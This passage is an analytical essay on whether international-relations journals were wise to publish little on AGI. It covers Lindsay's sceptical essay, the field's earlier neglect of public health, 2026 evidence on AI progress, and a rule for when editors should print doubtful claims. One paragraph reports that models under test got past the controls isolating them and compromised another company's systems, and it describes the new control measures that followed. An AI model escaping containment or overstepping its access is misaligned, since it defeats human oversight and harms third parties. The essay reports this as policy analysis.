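Schmidt also wrote a book on AI with Henry Kissinger and two other co-authors, and its chapter on security is one of the main targets of Lindsay's 2025 essay. The essay makes the best case that the journals served their readers well by publishing so little on AGI. The case against the journals is that a field devoted to power and war left it to others to study a possible upheaval in both.

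### The case for the filter

Lindsay complains that writers on AGI contradict themselves. Kissinger and his co-authors say AI will be a key determinant of world order, but also that it is "an unselectively destabilizing force". They expect leaders to lose trust in even their best intelligence, yet expect machines to kill precisely and with little uncertainty. In logic, anyone who accepts both a statement and its denial can prove anything, and Lindsay thinks people can similarly draw any conclusion they want from AGI.

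Taken literally, the charge is not quite right, because claims that seem opposed can both be true. Nuclear weapons may have kept the peace between the superpowers while giving each the means to destroy the other, and a general can doubt a spy's report while trusting a missile to hit its target. But no event could count against a theory that is compatible with order, chaos, dominance and collapse, and a referee would be right to reject a paper that proposed one. The narrower claim about dominance is better because it can be tested. It would be wrong if one state got far ahead in AI and its rivals stayed as independent as before.

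Shifting definitions cause a similar problem. An author can argue that AGI is near because AI already does a lot of paid office work, then argue that the first state with AGI will dominate the rest. The second claim requires a system that can also design weapons and run factories. Each claim might be defensible under its own definition, but the second doesn't follow from the first, and a referee would probably catch the switch.

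Lindsay also asks who profits. He cites forecasts that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. Companies that need such sums benefit when investors believe that AGI will solve every other problem, and defence contractors benefit when officials fear that China will get it first. Warnings of catastrophe can also benefit large companies, because they can lead to safety rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Lindsay calls this securitization and compares it with warnings of catastrophic cyberwar, which drew attention away from the more common problem of espionage. Like Burton's argument, Lindsay's helps explain how AGI got onto the political agenda but doesn't show that anyone exaggerated the danger.

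The companies' actions since the essay appeared only partly fit its account. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements, which could reflect a desire for rules that smaller rivals couldn't meet or sincere worry. Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded AI company, circulated a draft bill much weaker than one already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the company had put its business interests first. If so, Anthropic was acting out of self-interest, but by seeking lighter rules rather than heavier ones.

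IR scholars often judge whether a state means what it says by whether it gives anything up by saying it. By that test, some of the companies' alarm is sincere. OpenAI paused parts of its AI development for two weeks in the summer of 2026, its first such pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But two weeks is a short delay, and Axios pointed out in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

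The rest of the case for the filter is about the journals' limited space. *International Security* has had room for about 20 articles a year, so one on superintelligence would have displaced one on another subject. Lindsay lists several duller problems that he thinks deserve the attention, such as leaders who start long wars because they expect too much of AI, and officers who depend on it so heavily that they stop thinking for themselves. Scholars can study these with existing evidence. Readers can also find out what excites people in Silicon Valley from many other sources, but far fewer publications require an argument to first convince experts who gain nothing from its success. Journals that followed each new excitement would be less useful for providing that scrutiny.

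### The case for a blind spot

Bostrom had largely left open how other states would respond to a leader in AI, a question IR scholars were trained to answer. They had theories about why shifts in power cause wars, when threats deter, and why rivals cheat on agreements. Yet for about a decade the leading journals published almost nothing that applied those theories to AGI. When Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their sabotage proposal in 2025, they had hardly any refereed work on the subject to draw on.

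Congress now faces the same shortage. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would let a government AI centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require them to keep people in charge. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Whether such limits are wise depends partly on how China would respond. Chinese leaders might slow down too, or see a chance to catch up. They might also suspect a trick, as many Western experts did when Gorbachev began making concessions. Scholars of arms races have studied this kind of restraint for decades, but a member of Congress looking for refereed research on restraint in AI would find mainly a few formal models, most published outside the leading IR journals.

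Writers on AI also tend to assume that the world would be safer if the United States stayed well ahead. IR scholars have debated whether a world with one dominant power is peaceful since the end of the Cold War, and some think weaker states will combine against the leader. An IR referee would have made an author defend the assumption.

Few officials read the journals, so it is hard to name a decision that would have gone differently if more articles on AGI had been published. The shortage of articles probably had a slower, less direct effect. A student who started a doctorate in 2015 could have been advising a government by 2025, but with so little published work to build on, most supervisors would have had reason to discourage a dissertation on AGI. That would help explain why think tanks relied on such a small group of people when governments became interested.

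### Public health before COVID-19

IR journals have neglected a potentially enormous subject before. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the political scientist Cullen Hendrix looked up how often they had written about public health. Duck of Minerva's *Public Health Research in Mainstream International Relations Outlets* (2020) gives the results, based on TRIP's coding of 8,710 articles in 12 leading journals from 1980 to 2017. Public health ranked last of the 34 topics, at 0.5% of articles. That is about 44 articles in 38 years, and only some of those would have been about pandemics.

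Environmental issues ranked fifth from last but still got five times as much space as public health. Articles about the IR discipline itself made up almost 8% of the total. None of the 227 articles on a list of those most often taught in graduate courses was explicitly about public health.

Hendrix argued that IR scholars had studied disease but that their work had not become part of what the discipline considered central. Some had written well-regarded books on HIV/AIDS, and others had published on infectious disease in interdisciplinary journals or those of other fields. The same is true of AGI, which scholars could read about in *Global Policy* or *AI and Society* but seldom in the leading IR journals.

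Public health offered plenty of historical cases for referees who wanted them, including the influenza pandemic of 1918, HIV/AIDS and SARS. An author could write about how states had cooperated against those diseases without forecasting anything. If public health still came last in the comparison, a subject can do badly in these journals without any of the special difficulties that AGI has. AGI may also have been neglected partly because few people in the field thought of it as their subject.

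The neglect of public health doesn't show that neglected subjects usually turn out to be important. Hendrix checked the figures for public health because a pandemic had started, and people are unlikely to write a similar post about a disaster that never came. Suppose the journals neglect 30 possible upheavals, each with an independent 3% chance of happening in a given decade. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%. Critics would then have a good example in most decades, even though each neglected subject was unlikely to matter.

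The same arithmetic counts against the journals, because a field that neglects all 30 will probably be caught unprepared by at least one. An editor can't know which of them will happen but could take the small precaution of publishing an occasional article on each.

IR journals' neglect of public health probably did less harm than their neglect of AGI. When COVID-19 arrived, governments could turn to epidemiologists, who had their own refereed journals and a century of data. IR scholars could have added something on border closures or vaccine sharing, but the central expertise was in epidemiology. Much of the expertise missing on AGI concerned deterrence, bargaining and arms control, which computer scientists and philosophers could not supply.

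### How the claims have fared

By December 2026, events had borne out some claims about advanced AI and left others open. The claim that capabilities would grow very fast has held up best. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, when they were tested on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

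Statisticians have found problems with this measure but haven't overturned the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models passed quickly through that range. The growth since March 2025 came after models had passed it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in estimating how long people take could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This makes sense, because an error that stretches every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow.

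A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own results also show a weakness in the models' judgment. Its staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

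Bostrom's argument for very fast growth depends on AI systems helping to improve AI, and that has begun. METR examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the increase. In Bostrom's simple model, the crossover is the point where AI contributes as much as its developers do, which doubles the speed of progress. By that rough comparison, Anthropic was close to the crossover but had not reached it.

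The model then predicts an explosion, but real progress may not match that prediction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three links: better AI does more research work, that work has to produce more useful research, and that research has to produce better AI. The second link could weaken if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

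Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lindsay had complained that the data on AI progress were "highly interpreted and contested", and in this case outsiders can't see most of the data. A scholar who cited METR's finding in a journal article could not show referees the evidence behind it.

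The claim about control, once theoretical, now shapes company procedure. Axios reported that OpenAI wrote most of its safety framework in 2023, when many of the dangers in it were hypothetical, and was rewriting it by August 2026 because some of them had become real. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for developers to document why a training run is safe before they continue it.

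Governments have begun to act as well. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress, none of them yet law, that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. A White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A referee could no longer dismiss the subject as irrelevant to what governments do. These measures don't prove that people will lose control of AI, since a government can take precautions against a danger that turns out to be imaginary.

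| Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI capabilities will grow very fast | They have, most clearly on tasks with checkable answers |
| AI will speed up AI research | It has, to about twice the earlier pace at one leading company |
| Developers and governments will have to deal with control | Developers have changed how they train models, and Congress is considering bills |
| One state will gain a decisive strategic advantage | This has not happened |
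| People will lose control of AI, with catastrophic results | This has not happened |

The last two claims would matter most to IR, but events so far have tested them very little. Suppose someone in 2014 had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 2100 at 20%, spread evenly over the 86 years. That implies a chance of less than 3% that it would happen by 2026, so the fact that it hasn't should lower the estimate only to about 18%. Rapid growth is only the first premise of the argument for dominance, and doesn't show that a lead in AI can overcome a nuclear deterrent.

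### Lindsay's "approximately zero"

Lindsay is unusual among the sceptics in giving a number. He puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", and compares it to the chance of the planet spontaneously turning into a giant baby. His reason is that AI systems have no stake in anything, a point he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". People who decide on a war care about its outcome and may die in it, and Lindsay thinks no amount of data can supply what this adds to their judgment.

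None of the dates he forecast has arrived. His strict definition requires a single system that exceeds people in all areas of cognition. METR's staff found that no public model meets it when they looked at evaluations that models had designed. By this definition, the forecast has not been proved wrong in its first year.

Lindsay's definition of AGI also makes the forecast less relevant to IR. A system that could find submarines, design missiles and run factories better than any person could change the balance of power, but it would not be AGI in his sense if it were worse than people at comforting a frightened child. Most definitions are less demanding, and under those the forecast of "approximately zero" looks much harder to defend after the growth of the past year.

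In the essay, Lindsay calls it "a big if" whether developers can take people out of the work of improving AI. They have made some progress. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue, which is close to the division between prediction and judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay described.

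The agents' record was also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one important area. Yet Cotra (2026), a forecaster looking at the same period, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

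How much this evidence should change someone's mind depends on how likely they thought AGI was beforehand. Suppose the past year's progress was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2041 as in one where it doesn't. Someone who began at 10% should move to about 53%. Someone who began at 0.1% should move only to about 1%, and could reasonably still call that approximately zero. Someone who really meant the giant baby comparison would hardly move at all, and probably nothing short of AGI itself would persuade them. Lindsay might reply that they shouldn't move, because belief in AGI rests on a misunderstanding of what minds are. But that is a philosophical argument, which test scores can't settle.

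He also warned that AI investment might be a bubble and that a crash could be worse for global security than any intelligence explosion. A year later Anthropic had a very successful stock market flotation, as Newsroom America notes. This is weak evidence against his warning, since one would expect successful flotations in a bubble too.

### When is a doubtful claim worth printing?

An editor has to decide whether to publish a paper even when unsure whether its claim is right. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is right, *B* the benefit of studying it early if it is, and *H* the harm of printing an error if it isn't. The expected value of publishing is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit is 20 times the harm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so an editor following this rule would publish papers even on claims that are very probably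 wrong.

The rule leaves out the value of the article that the paper displaces. If that value is *D*, the threshold rises to (*C* + *D*)/(*B* + *C*). The table shows the effect when *D* is twice the cost of an error.

| Benefit of early study | Threshold if space is free | Threshold if a good article loses its place |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to *C* | 50% | Never worth publishing |
| 4 times *C* | 20% | 60% |
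| 20 times *C* | 5% | 14% |
| 100 times *C* | 1% | 3% |

Errors may also do more harm as they accumulate. If *International Security* gave all 20 of a year's places to different claims, each with a 5% chance of being right, on average one would be right and 19 wrong, for a gain of 20*C* and a loss of 19*C*. Under the rule, this is barely worth doing, but readers who had watched 19 claims fail might stop trusting the journal and ignore the one that was right. The rule is therefore a much better reason to publish a few such papers than to accept them all. That suits AGI, because the first careful article on a neglected subject usually adds more than the twentieth.

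Authors could also abuse the rule by inflating *B*, which is the difference that the article would make and is much smaller than the stakes. If a claim concerns the survival of humanity, *B* may seem so large that the threshold falls almost to zero and any sufficiently frightening paper gets in. If avoiding a disaster is worth a million times *C* and the article lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 50,000, then *B* is 20 times *C*. Nobody can tell whether the true figure is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 50 million, and at the second figure the paper would be worth printing only if the claim was almost certainly right.

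The value of *p* is just as hard to settle. The two groups of forecasters who tried to resolve their disagreement about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%. For a paper on that risk, the benefit would need to be only four times the loss by the first estimate, but more than 830 times the loss by the second. The average of the two estimates is about 10%, which is above the 5% threshold. But it would be about 10% even if the sceptics had said zero, so the more alarmed group almost entirely determines the result. An editor who deferred to the sceptics instead would have underestimated how fast AI has recently progressed.

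Many scholars would object that the rule rests on a misunderstanding of what a journal is for. Referees certify that an argument is sound and that its evidence supports its conclusion, not that events will go a certain way. Publishing a careful paper on what states would do if one of them got AGI first would not be a mistake even if nobody ever built AGI, just as publishing a sound study of how to fight a nuclear war is not a mistake even though no such war has happened. Referees should still reject a careless paper, even if its predictions turn out to be correct.

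This objection is mostly right, but it helps people who write about AGI at least as much as their critics. If referees judge only the argument, then doubts about whether AGI will arrive are not enough to reject a paper about what would follow if it did. Those doubts matter when editors choose among several sound papers or decide whether a subject deserves a special issue, and the rule is better suited to those choices. At *International Security*, a special issue on AGI would take up about a quarter of one year's space for articles, and each paper in it would still have to satisfy the referees.
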